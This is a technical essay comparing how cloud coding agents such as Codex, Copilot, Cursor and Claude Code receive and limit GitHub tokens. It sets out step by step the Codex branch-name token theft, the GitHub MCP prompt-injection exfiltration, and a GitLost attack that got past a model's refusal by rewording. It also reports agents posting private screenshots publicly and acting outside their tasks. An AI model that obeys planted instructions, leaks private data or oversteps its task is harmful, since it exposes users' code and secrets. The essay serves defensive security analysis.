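GitHub's "Contents" permission applies to a whole repository, so a token that can push to one branch can usually push to any unprotected branch. Organisations can require a review or passing tests before a branch changes, but only repositories where someone has set up these rules are protected.

Regardless of these rules, Copilot can push to only one branch per task. When someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, that is the pull request's branch. For other tasks, it is a new branch that GitHub creates with a name starting with `copilot/`. The agent can't run `git push` itself. It uses a simple push operation that GitHub provides, which doesn't let it choose a different branch. By default, GitHub also waits for a person with write access to approve automated workflows before running them on Copilot's changes, so a push doesn't immediately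 start jobs that might have wider permissions.

The other products rely mostly on the repository's own rules to limit what the agent can change. OpenAI says that Codex respects branch protection. Vibe can't bypass required reviews or tests, or the CODEOWNERS file, which names the people who must approve changes to particular files. Cursor says its agents work on a separate branch, but doesn't claim that GitHub would reject a push to another one. Cognition recommends protecting the main branch so that all required checks pass "before Devin can merge changes", which implies that Devin may be able to merge code into an unprotected branch. Google mentions only that the user chooses a branch for Jules to work on.

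In a personal repository with no protection rules, only Copilot among the six agents has a documented limit that stops it from writing to the main branch.

### Cursor's missing permission

Cursor gives its cloud agent a token with fewer permissions than its GitHub App has. GitHub shows customers the app's permissions when they install it. A customer copied the list into *Cursor cloud agent access to github issues*, and it included read and write access to code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflows.

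Customers had noticed the difference by March 2026. In *Cloud agent having issue with Github Permissions*, one reported that an agent could push and pull code, but that `gh` commands for issues and pull requests failed even though they had worked before.

*Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write despite GitHub App being granted Issues* (MishaTheMisha, June 2026) gives the clearest diagnosis. A Cursor customer wanted a scheduled agent to audit code and file an issue for each problem. In a test run from the agent's machine, the agent could read a private repository's details and push a new branch, but GitHub blocked it from creating an issue or commenting on one. GitHub's reply listed the missing permission as `issues=write`. The organisation had granted the app that permission, so Cursor must have left it out when requesting the token. The test covered only one repository, so it doesn't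 show whether the token worked in others.

In *Cursor GitHub App Does Not Have Issue View or Create Permissions*, a Cursor employee confirmed that the app requests broad permissions but that Cursor requests a narrower token for the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent runs. Cursor hadn't decided whether to add issue access to the token or remove it from the supported permissions listed in its documentation.

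The mismatch may have arisen because one app serves several products. Cursor says it requests the issues permission to track bugs found during reviews, and it sells a separate code reviewer called Bugbot. A provider that runs several products through one app has to request every permission that any of them needs. Giving each product a token with only the permissions it needs is good practice, and GitHub makes this easy when an app requests a token. But the cloud agent's token left out access to issues, which many customers needed because asking an agent to fix issue 22 is an ordinary way to assign work.

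### The workaround

Cursor's staff told MishaTheMisha that they were working on the problem, and that in the meantime some users had added a `GH_TOKEN` with the `repo` scope to their cloud agent settings. In *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions*, an employee gave more careful instructions, telling the user to create a personal access token with access to issues and pull requests "for the repos you need" and save it as `GH_TOKEN` in the cloud environment's settings. The `gh` program in the sandbox would then use this token instead of the built-in one.

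The two pieces of advice lead to very different tokens. Only a fine-grained token can be limited to issues and pull requests in chosen repositories, and the developer in the example could limit it to the repository with the bug. A classic token with the `repo` scope can reach all 40 repositories. The careful instructions could also mislead users, because their sample value begins with `ghp_`, the prefix of a classic token. A user who looked for a token matching the sample would end up on the page for classic tokens, which has no separate scope for issues, and would probably tick `repo`.

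The agent could then do far more than access issues, including change code and settings outside the repository where the developer started it. Cursor checks the developer's rights to a repository before starting the agent there, but GitHub handles the later requests and accepts the added token wherever it is valid. So neither the employer's selection of 5 repositories nor Cursor's blocklist would stop the agent from using the token elsewhere. Cursor says agents can reach only the repositories authorised through the customer's Git connection, but that would no longer be true for that session.

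By contrast, Cursor could have solved the original problem by adding one line for issues to its token request. The agent would then have had access to issues in repositories it could already change. MishaTheMisha suggested making this an option for each repository or automation, and Brian_Heise asked for permissions that users could configure.

Cursor doesn't appear to have fixed the problem by late 2026. Some time after 7 July, an employee told durden in *Cloud Agents claim they can't access gh CLI (403)* that the company wanted to fix it in the long term, "but we aren't there yet", and pointed to the workarounds. On 9 November, MishaTheMisha's discussion still contained complaints and no announcement of a fix. One customer there found that Grok Bot, which they described as another Cursor product, could create and label issues through the same installation. Cursor's built-in tool for opening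 pull requests also worked. Both facts support the diagnosis that the restriction is in the token for each cloud agent run, not the app.

### How a narrow token leads to a broad one

The principle of least privilege favors giving the agent less than the app's full grant, but an agent that starts from an issue needs permission to read it. When the token lacks a permission the task needs, the developer finds out in the middle of the work, often from an error message that doesn't mention the fix. Developers can fix the problem themselves with a personal access token, but the broadest kind, the classic token, is also the quickest to create. Freelancers often have to use a classic token anyway.

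The added token also remains in place after the problem is solved. Cursor keeps a secret until someone deletes it, and a classic token may have no expiry date. A developer who added one in June to read a single issue could still be giving it to every cloud session in December.

Codex users have run into similar limits. In *How to set up git and GitHub CLI (gh) for Codex Web*, an OpenAI forum user complained that Codex couldn't look at existing pull requests or update the description of one without new commits. The user thought such tight restrictions forced people to do the setup themselves and left them "in a much less safe situation". The user had decided not to add a personal token for their organisation's repository, because everyone else there could use it "as me".

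It isn't clear who can use an added token. According to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*, only the cloud agent's user can see a secret, but elsewhere Cursor tells customers that secrets belong to a workspace or team. If a colleague's session could use a token that the developer had saved for the team, Cursor's check of the colleague's own GitHub rights would lose much of its value, because the colleague's agent could act with the developer's rights.

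If the user saves the token as a "Runtime Secret", Cursor removes its value from the agent's transcript, tool results and commits. This doesn't reduce what the token can reach, and programs on the machine can still use it because it is an environment variable. Until 31 March 2026, a flaw let malicious web pages run code in some Cursor sessions and read their environment variables, according to *CVE-2026-61613 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). An attacker who found a classic token there could have used it in every repository the developer could reach.

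These cases come from forum posts, so we don't know how many users added a token or which kind they chose. Some surely did without one. In *Cloud Agent not able to load GitHub issue*, a customer faced the same error, and pasting the issue's text into the prompt was a much safer way around it. That is enough for fixing a bug, but not for an agent that has to file issues on a schedule. Customers who never needed issues were better off with the narrow token, so the episode doesn't show that Cursor should have given its agents every permission the app was granted. The harm came from leaving people who needed one more permission with no way to get it except a personal token.

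### The six products compared

The dates show when the provider's documentation described the product this way. "Not stated" means the provider's documentation on repository access doesn't settle the point.

| Product | Token behind the session | Private repositories within reach | Branch limits | Are the user's own rights checked? | Can a user add another token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex (June 2026) | Installation token for each operation | Within the connector's selection; whether each token covers only one repository is not stated | The repository's protection rules | Yes, but how, and whether before reading, is not stated | Forum users discuss doing so; rules not stated |
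| GitHub Copilot cloud agent (after May 2026) | Token limited to one repository; type not stated | One by default | One branch, plus protection rules | Yes, write access required | Administrators can, through Agents secrets |
| Mistral Vibe Code Web (undated) | User access token | Those open to both user and app; one owner per project | The repository's protection rules | Yes, by GitHub on each request | Not stated |
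| Cursor (September to November 2026) | Installation token with reduced permissions | Those open to both user and app; several per session possible | Separate branch by practice; no firm limit stated | Yes, write access required | Yes, and staff have recommended it |
| Google Jules (July 2026) | Not stated; probably a GitHub App token | User picks one per task; the token's own reach is not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
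| Cognition Devin (December 2026) | GitHub App connection shared by the organisation; token type not stated | All those granted to the Devin organisation | None stated; Cognition advises protecting the main branch | Only for `/devin` comments on pull requests | Users can store secrets; rules for GitHub tokens not stated |

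## Can the token be stolen from the cloud machine?

A thief who copies a GitHub token out of a cloud session can normally use it from any computer, without the limits that the agent's provider places on the session. In December 2025, researchers at Phantom Labs, the research arm of the security company BeyondTrust, showed that they could use a branch name to steal tokens from OpenAI's Codex.

### The Codex branch-name flaw

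When a user starts a Codex task, OpenAI receives the prompt, the environment to use and a branch name. Its servers start a container, an isolated space for running programs, and clone the repository into it. Codex put the branch name into a command for the container's shell, the program that runs typed commands, without making sure that the shell would treat it only as a name, so the container also ran any command the name contained. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* explains that the cloning step used the GitHub token in plain text, so the injected command could copy it.

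The researchers got the token out through the task's output and through requests to the internet, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). OpenAI turns off the agent's internet access by default, but the injected command ran during setup, when the container needs the internet to install the project's dependencies. The language model was not involved in the theft, so training it to resist malicious instructions would not have prevented it.

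An attacker could steal other people's tokens by adding a branch with a malicious name to a shared repository and waiting for colleagues to run Codex on it. Using such a name in their own task would expose only their own token. The researchers could make the name look ordinary in Codex, SC Media reports, and making the branch the default would catch more people. They also automated the theft from several users of one repository, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise*. Contributors to an open-source project may work for different companies, so one branch could have exposed tokens from several of them.

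The flaw exposed two kinds of token. *AI Security*, hasamba's short summary of BeyondTrust's report, calls the one in ordinary tasks a GitHub user access token. The other was an installation token, which the researchers could take from a separate code review container. Codex started this container when someone mentioned `@codex` in a comment or pull request on the malicious branch.

OpenAI's connector is a GitHub App, so the first kind of token, a user access token, would have reached only the 3 repositories in the running example that both the developer and the app could access. Most press accounts call it an "OAuth token", which might suggest the kind that reaches all 40 private repositories. Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens* describes the tokens as giving full control over private repositories, which is too strong for a token limited to the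 app's permissions. Those permissions were still broad. By default they included repositories, workflows, branches and an organisation's private resources, according to hasamba's list. The installation token could have reached all 5 of the employer's selected repositories if Codex hadn't narrowed it.

An attacker could also have started from a developer's laptop. SiliconANGLE reports that the researchers could reproduce the attack by contacting OpenAI's servers directly with the login that Codex's local programs store. Someone who had stolen that login could therefore have used it to get a GitHub token.

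BeyondTrust reported the flaw on 16 December 2025. According to hasamba, OpenAI released a first fix a week later and a specific fix for branch names on 22 January 2026. On 30 January it strengthened that protection and reduced Codex's GitHub token access. OpenAI rated the flaw critical on 5 February and allowed BeyondTrust to publish, which BeyondTrust did on 30 March. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI also tightened its control over tokens inside containers and limited their scope and lifetime during tasks. The press accounts mention no thefts outside the researchers' tests.

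### What a short lifetime and a narrow token each prevent

By June 2026, OpenAI was describing Codex's tokens as short-lived, "least-privilege" installation tokens. Ordinary tasks had exposed user access tokens in December, so OpenAI seems to have changed the token type between those dates, but the change does not appear in any account of the fixes.

The tokens that the researchers stole were short-lived too, so BeyondTrust looked for a way to steal and use one before it expired, according to SecurityWeek. A program can usually clone a repository in seconds or minutes. If each clone took a minute, a thief making one at a time could copy 60 repositories with a one-hour token, more than the developer's 40. A thief who is ready to use the token immediately therefore gains little from having eight hours instead of one.

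A short lifetime helps much more against a thief who finds the token later, perhaps in an old log. It also stops a thief from returning next week to read new code, which an OAuth app token or a classic personal access token might allow. *GitHub App*, the documentation for fnox, a tool that supplies secrets to programs, shows that users can revoke an installation token before GitHub's one-hour limit. If a provider revoked the token as soon as the clone finished, a thief might have only seconds to use it.

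But the token's expiry doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. With write access, the thief could push harmful code, and with an OAuth app token, they could add a collaborator to a repository the victim administers. The collaborator would keep access after the token expired. In the Codex attack, the malicious branch would also have exposed a new token each time someone ran a task on it.

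Limiting the token to one repository would have done more to stop this attack. The attacker already needed push access to the shared repository to create the branch, so a stolen token limited to that repository would have added little except another identity to act under and perhaps some extra permissions. A token for all 5 of the employer's repositories could have given them access to 4 more. A read-only token for the clone would also have kept the attacker from changing anything with it.

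The benefit is smaller if the thief is an outsider who gets into the container some other way, such as a malicious package. They would gain access to a repository they couldn't read before, which might well be the one they wanted.

### Removing secrets before the agent starts

Another defence is to remove the token before the agent starts work. Codex does this with the secrets that customers store for their setup scripts, deleting them from the environment once the scripts have run and before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*. The agent works offline by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. When the agent finishes, Codex shows the user the changes and lets them open a pull request, so the agent doesn't need a GitHub token to deliver its work.

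This prevents a misled agent, or a malicious test that the agent runs, from reading the secret. It does not protect the setup phase, when the Codex flaw exposed the token. Packages can also run code as a setup script installs them, while the secrets are present and the internet is available. *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes a related weakness that Phantom Labs has since found elsewhere, which exposed an agent's credentials for Amazon's cloud services.

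A setup script can also leave a copy of a secret behind. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, an OpenAI forum user wanted to download private code that a project depended on, so their script wrote a GitHub token into Git's configuration for use in every download. Codex removes secrets from the environment, but OpenAI doesn't mention removing copies from files, so the token would presumably still be in the configuration when the agent started.

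Colleagues might be able to read the token too. Codex saves the container after setup and reuses it for up to 12 hours, and on Business and Enterprise plans everyone with access to the environment shares the saved copy. A script can prevent this by deleting the token from the configuration after the download, but only if its author thinks to include that step.

Some agents need a secret, for example to test code against an outside service. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a forum user considered having the setup script copy secrets into the persistent environment, but recognised that this would be no safer than entering them as ordinary environment variables, which Codex keeps for the whole task. Another user replied that they never let a secret enter the model's context. When they run agents locally, a separate tool makes the authenticated request.

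### Claude Code's GitHub proxy

A credential proxy uses the same idea. The agent sends a request without the token, and a service outside the sandbox adds the token and forwards the request. Anthropic recommends this to companies that run their own agents, and notes that the proxy can also restrict which services an agent contacts and keep a log.

The proxy has to read a request to add a token to it, but traffic to GitHub is encrypted, and an ordinary proxy can only pass it along without reading it. The proxy can instead decrypt each request, add the token and encrypt it again, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can use a tool that makes the request from outside the sandbox. OpenAI also advises developers who build their own agents to use a "credential broker", another name for this kind of proxy.

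In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a push takes these steps:

1. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token encrypted on its own servers and gives Git on the virtual machine a separate credential for the proxy.
2. Git sends the push to the proxy with that credential.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the push. It refuses to delete branches or to push anything that isn't a branch, such as a tag.
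4. The proxy replaces the credential with the real GitHub token and sends the push to GitHub.

Requests to GitHub's API work in a similar way. A program that reads the `GH_TOKEN` variable on the machine finds only the placeholder `proxy-injected`. The proxy replaces this placeholder with the real token after a request leaves the machine. According to Anthropic, the proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session and returns an error for any others.

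If Claude Code had a flaw like the one in Codex, the injected command would expose the placeholder and the proxy credential, but not the GitHub token. The command could still send requests through the proxy during the session. Anthropic doesn't specify how long the proxy credential lasts or whether it would work from another computer, so it's hard to judge what a thief could do with that credential alone.

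The proxy is especially useful after token sync. The synced token may reach 40 repositories, but code on the virtual machine can use the API only for the ones attached to the session. Anthropic's software enforces that limit, though, and GitHub would accept the token for all 40. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that the parts the company built itself have often been the weakest, and describes a custom proxy that let data out of another product. A mistake in the GitHub proxy could do more harm with a synced token than with a token for one repository. The proxy can't help if someone steals the stored tokens from Anthropic's servers.

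Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced the cloud service in October 2025, gave the example of the proxy ensuring that Git pushed only to the configured branch. But by 22 November 2026, Anthropic stated that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and recommended using GitHub's own branch rules for that. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Companies can also run cloud sessions on their own machines. They then have to supply the Git credentials themselves, and they get the protection of Anthropic's proxy only if they opt in.

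### Tokens that users put in the sandbox

A user can defeat the proxy's protection by adding a personal token to the environment's settings as `GH_TOKEN`. Claude Code passes the token unchanged to the virtual machine, where any command or anyone else who uses the environment can read it. If it's a classic token with the `repo` scope, a thief could copy it and use it from their own computer on all 40 repositories without going through the proxy.

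Cursor users added personal tokens because the built-in one couldn't handle issues. In Claude Code, `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail because the proxy blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main APIs. Users may be tempted to add a personal token there too, but the proxy blocks GraphQL requests even when they use one, so adding it would create the risk of theft without fixing the commands. Anthropic suggests `gh api` instead, which uses the other API and works through the proxy without a personal token.

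Network restrictions may not keep a stolen token inside the machine. By default, Claude Code sessions can reach a long list of approved sites, including Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where anyone can rent storage. Anthropic warns companies that an agent can send data to any site they allow.

For services other than GitHub, Claude Code offers "network secrets". The user stores a key and lists the sites that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key to requests to those sites. This doesn't work during setup, because the connection to the proxy starts only after the setup script finishes. The environment's variables aren't available then either, so a script that needs a key for a private package server may have to contain the key, and anyone who uses the environment can read the script. If the script writes the key to a file, Claude Code may save the file along with the installed packages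 and reuse it in new sessions for about seven days.

Logging in from inside a sandbox can have the same effect. Docker, which sells cloud sandboxes for agents, keeps stored secrets outside the sandbox's files. But if a user signs in through the agent, the agent can save the login credentials to a file inside the sandbox, and copies of the sandbox can include that file. Docker advises users to sign out and remove the saved credentials before making a copy.

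### Copilot's push service, and doing without a proxy

Copilot uses a simple push operation in place of `git push`, so someone who stole its credential could presumably change only the branch set for the task. GitHub doesn't specify whether the credential would work outside Copilot's environment.

The push service doesn't protect the code that Copilot has already downloaded. GitHub relies on a firewall to keep the agent from sending that code elsewhere. The push service also doesn't protect the "Agents secrets" that administrators add. If one of them is a broad GitHub token, anyone who steals it can use it to push code.

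Ellipsis, a smaller provider of cloud agents, lets the agent hold a real token. According to Ellipsis' *Permissions*, each sandbox gets its own installation token, which lasts an hour and covers only the repositories in that sandbox. Customers can narrow its permissions, down to read-only. Malicious code can steal this token, and the thief could use it outside the sandbox for the rest of the hour. But in the running example, the thief could reach only the repository with the bug, because GitHub itself would enforce the limit.

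A broad token behind a proxy is not clearly safer than a narrow one in the sandbox, because the proxy makes theft much harder but the narrow token limits what a thief gets. A provider can combine the two protections by requesting a token for one repository and keeping it behind a proxy. A mistake in the proxy would then expose only that repository. Token sync makes this difficult because the provider receives a token that someone else created and can't reduce its scopes.

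### Stealing the account instead

An attacker who takes over a user's account with the provider doesn't need to steal a GitHub token. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts by combining two serious flaws, starting from a bug in OpenAI's community forum. One employee's Codex environment gave them access to OpenAI's internal code on GitHub. Less than 72 hours after they began, they opened one harmless pull request and stopped.

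None of the designs above would have prevented this, since the service was using its token for an account that had permission. Limiting each session to one repository might not have helped much either, because the researchers had reached a monorepo, a single repository that holds many projects.

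## What can a misled agent do with access it was properly given?

An attacker who tricks the agent doesn't need to steal a token. A credential proxy prevents the attacker from copying the token, but it still adds the token to the requests the attacker gets the agent to make.

Attackers usually mislead an agent through prompt injection. They plant instructions in something the agent will read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The model receives the user's request and the material it looks up as text in the same context, so it can mistake instructions in that material for the user's.

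### The GitHub MCP demonstration

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. A program called an MCP server offers the agent a set of operations, such as listing a repository's issues or opening a pull request. GitHub publishes an MCP server for its service. This server works through the user's account, so the agent can also reach the user's private information, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

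In May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs used the server to get private data out of a demonstration account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack, which goes as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue in the user's public repository, as any GitHub user can, and includes instructions for an agent.
2. The user asks their agent to look at the repository's open issues.
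3. The agent reads the planted issue and starts following it.
4. The agent reads the user's private repositories.
5. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository containing what it found, and anyone can read it.

The public repository in the test held a simple Pac-Man game. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, and the user's request was ordinary. The resulting pull request revealed the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

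Nothing in the MCP server malfunctioned, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. A check of the user's rights, such as Cursor's, would also have found nothing wrong, because the user was entitled to read the private repositories and to open pull requests in the public one. This is a confused deputy problem in which the real requester is a stranger who never contacts the service and whose rights nobody checks.

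Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each operation by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but someone who has just approved fifty harmless requests is unlikely to study the next one closely. A cloud session may not prompt the user at all.

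### Where a narrower token would have broken the chain

A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the attack at step 4. The agent would still have read the planted issue and might have tried to follow its instructions, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories. It could still have opened a pull request, but with nothing private in it. A token that was also read-only would have blocked the pull request too.

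This defence works even if the attacker fools the agent completely. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, argues more generally that taking control of the model gains an attacker nothing if access limits in the surrounding system block the action.

Parkinson and colleagues work out how much unnecessary access an agent can have in this situation. If a user connects GitHub's MCP server with a classic personal access token that has the `repo` scope, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools in that repository. They conclude that a fine-grained token with read access to that repository alone would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build,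 which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

Suppose the developer in the running example also maintains a public library and asks an agent to go through its issues. An attacker could plant an issue with instructions that send the agent to the developer's private repositories. With an OAuth app token, the agent could reach any of the 40. With a user access token it could reach 3, and with an installation token for the library alone it could reach none. Claude Code's proxy should also block requests for the 40, since they aren't attached to the session.

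Invariant Labs recommended a similar rule for MCP, enforced by software that checks each operation before it runs. After the agent has used one repository, the software blocks operations on any other for the rest of the session. Unlike with a single-repository token, nobody has to choose the repository in advance. But the rule prevents the tasks for which Cursor recommends sessions with several repositories. Such a session meets all the conditions for the attack if one repository is public and another is private.

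### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft a "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads text that may contain malicious instructions, and can send information out. In the demonstration, the private repositories held the data, the public issue contained the instructions, and the pull request sent the data out. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the leak.

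Parkinson and colleagues build on a related guideline called the Agents Rule of Two. In their version, no session may combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally or change something. They add that the session's history matters as well as its current permissions. If an agent reads the payroll code and then loses access to the payroll repository, the code remains in its context and the agent can still repeat it. Revoking a token halfway through a session therefore doesn't make it safe to show the agent a stranger's bug report.

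A coding agent's ordinary work often involves all three. It reads private code, looks up documentation or reads bug reports, and delivers its work by sending something to GitHub. It's hard to remove any of them completely without making the agent much less useful.

Agents can also leak private data when nobody has planted instructions. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the security researchers Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 repositories. Developers had asked agents to prove that user interface changes worked. The agents worked from the command line, but GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, so some agents put the screenshots in public repositories where reviewers could see them.

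At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots of a utility company's billing records there. Glow Labs reproduced this behaviour with Claude Code, using the Opus 5 model, in a test on a Minesweeper game. The agents had private data and a way to send it out, but no malicious text was involved, so defences that look for such text would have found nothing.

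In 93% of the cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. An agent with a token limited to the employer's private repository couldn't have created a public one in the employee's account. The manufacturer's agent ran on a laptop, where it could use the developer's own access, so this is evidence about broad logins more than about cloud sessions. However, token sync sends the same kind of login to the cloud.

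### Network allowlists

A network allowlist restricts the sandbox to certain websites, so a misled agent can't send code directly to an attacker's server. GitHub uses one in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents inside automated jobs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, all the agent's web traffic goes through a proxy that blocks any domain not on the list.

But an agent that has to read issues or open pull requests needs access to GitHub, and GitHub hosts millions of pages that anyone can read. A domain allowlist can't distinguish a comment in a private repository from one in a public repository. In the MCP demonstration, the data went from GitHub to GitHub, so an allowlist containing only GitHub's addresses wouldn't have stopped the leak.

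Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) describes another attack through GitHub, in which a hidden prompt could make the Copilot assistant search its user's private repositories. The data then left through GitHub's own service for displaying images safely, which an administrator would have had little reason to block.

A proxy can look inside each request to check which repository it concerns, but it has to do this for every way of reaching GitHub. Airut, a system for giving Claude Code tasks by email and Slack, enforced a repository limit on one of GitHub's two main APIs, but its developer found that the limit did not cover the other (Haulos, *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*). Airut 0.24.0 fixed this by checking the repository in requests to the second API and letting administrators choose which operations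 to allow there.

Haulos also points out that GitHub's token limits leave a gap, because any logged-in account, including an app, can open an issue in any public repository. Suppose an agent has a token for only one private repository and reads a malicious web page while working there. The token would keep the agent out of the other 39, but the agent could still post that repository's code in a public issue unless something else blocked the request. A narrow token would have been enough against the MCP attack because that attack started from a public repository.

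Codex works offline by default, which avoids much of this, but working offline suits only tasks that need nothing beyond the code the agent already has.

Providers can also inspect the data an agent sends out. GitHub (2025) added a check to its MCP server that looks for passwords, keys and other secrets in operations involving public repositories, and blocks them. This is useful because a leaked key can give access to other systems. But a salary or a description of an unreleased product doesn't look like a key, so the check would probably have let through everything published in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

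### Filtering what the agent reads

Other defences try to remove malicious instructions before the agent sees them. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub cleans the text of issues, pull requests and comments by stripping invisible control characters, converting HTML tags into plain text, replacing lookalike characters and removing links to sites it doesn't trust. This makes it harder to write instructions that an agent can read but people looking at the issue can't see.

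An attacker can also write the instructions in ordinary sentences, which leaves no hidden text to remove. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors failed to catch its attack. Claude 4 Opus's safety training didn't prevent it either, though that model dates from May 2025 and newer ones may resist better. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls content filtering "a cat-and-mouse game". Attackers reword their instructions or split them across several fields, and a filter strict enough to catch them all would block too much legitimate text.

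GitHub therefore also filters by author. Its integrity filtering gives each item a trust level that depends mainly on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has accepted it. Merged pull requests rank highest, followed by content from the repository's owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and then from people with no history there. Anything below the chosen level never reaches the agent. In public repositories, GitHub by default shows the agent only merged content and content from owners, members and collaborators.

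This filter would probably have stopped the MCP attack at step 3, because an outsider planted the issue. The agent wouldn't have needed to recognise the instructions as malicious. But a project that wants an agent to sort bug reports from the public has to lower the filter's level or have a maintainer approve each report first. Lowering the level exposes the agent to the people the filter was meant to exclude.

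GitHub doesn't apply this filter in private repositories by default and treats everything there as approved. If a colleague pastes a customer's email into an issue, the customer's words count as coming from a trusted author. The filter also covers only content from GitHub, so it doesn't screen web pages.

### Safe outputs

Agentic Workflows goes further than most products in separating the agent from write access. The agent runs in a job with read-only permissions. To comment on an issue or open a pull request, it submits a request, which GitHub stores until the agent has finished. A separate job with write permission then carries out the request if it passes the checks. GitHub calls this system safe outputs.

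GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the workflow's author decides which kinds of write the agent can make and how many, for example at most three pull requests per run. Software then removes secrets and can remove links. GitHub also has a second AI agent check the stored requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and none are sent if it finds a problem. The second agent uses the same AI engine as the first with different instructions, so an attacker who can fool one might have a fair chance of fooling the other.

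According to GitHub's *Authentication*, Agentic Workflows rejects OAuth user tokens for two of its standard settings because they are too broad to limit properly for automation. Claude Code's `/web-setup` sends this kind of token to the cloud if the developer logged in to `gh` through the browser.

In July 2026, the security company Noma Labs showed how a misled agent could leak private data despite safe outputs. Levi's *GitLost* describes how the researchers posted an issue, written to look like a routine request from a sales executive, in a public repository. The agent read a file from a private repository in the same organisation and posted its contents as a public comment. The model had refused a plainer version, but the researchers got past the refusal by rewording the request.

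The workflow's author had allowed the agent to post comments, and this comment went to the issue the agent was supposed to answer. The private file apparently contained ordinary text, with no password for a scanner to find. Checks on the type, number and format of writes can't catch a leak like this, because the only thing wrong with the comment was where its contents came from.

Noma Labs ran the test on its own repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to a workflow with too many permissions and a model that the researchers could manipulate. The workflow could read other repositories in the organisation and post publicly. By default, GitHub lets the agent read only the current repository and public ones, so somebody has to add a token before it can read any other private repository. The `allowed-repos`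 setting then defaults to `"all"`, which covers everything the token can reach. Changing it to `"current"` would have stopped this attack at the same point as the MCP attack, when the agent tried to read the private repository.

According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, Noma Labs' advice includes giving agents the minimum permissions and restricting what they can post publicly. The second measure matters if the agent needs to read several private repositories, for example to answer questions about how they fit together. It can do this fairly safely if only people with access to those repositories can read its answers.

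GitHub Next describes a system that would enforce this automatically by labeling private data with the repository it came from. An agent that has read from a private repository could write only to places cleared for that repository's data. At the time of that description, Agentic Workflows tracked where private data went but didn't block leaks. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the documentation for the gateway between the agent and its tools, now describes policies that restrict where agents can write as well as what they can read. In July 2026, developers were also working on a setting to permit flows from private to public repositories, which suggests that blocking them was to become the default.

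Such a rule would have stopped both attacks without limiting the agent to one repository. It would also block some legitimate work, such as writing public release notes after reading private code, unless someone made an exception.

### Harm inside the one permitted repository

Limiting an agent to one repository doesn't protect that repository. If the repository is private and a misled agent can send data out, the agent can leak all the code in it, which in a monorepo may be most of a company's software.

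With write access, the agent can also change the code. An attacker might get it to weaken a security check in the middle of a long, otherwise useful pull request. Branch rules keep the change out of the main branch until somebody approves it, but this helps only if the reviewer notices the weakened check. If the change is merged and the repository holds a library that other projects download, the damage could spread to repositories that the agent's token never covered.

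An agent may be able to do harm without a reviewer's approval. According to Haulos, code an agent pushes can change what GitHub's automated jobs do. Those jobs run outside the agent's sandbox, often with unrestricted internet access and the repository's stored secrets. A provider can deny the agent permission to edit the files that define the jobs, but a job that runs the project's tests will still run any test the agent has changed. By default, Copilot waits for a person to approve these jobs, which prevents this if the person looks at the changes first. Airut instead runs the jobs in their own sandbox.

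An agent with lesser permissions can still cause trouble. GitHub's examples are an agent that floods maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, and one that adds offensive links. Safe outputs handles these well, because a limit of three pull requests applies no matter what the agent has read. Safe outputs helps much less against a single harmful change in a permitted pull request.

Agents also do things in a repository that nobody asked for, even without an attacker. Rashidi's survey cites a measurement in which agents took well-meant actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the survey addresses this problem. An agent asked to fix one bug might also rewrite a neighbouring file, and GitHub would accept both changes because the token allows both.

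## Should the agent act as the user or under its own identity?

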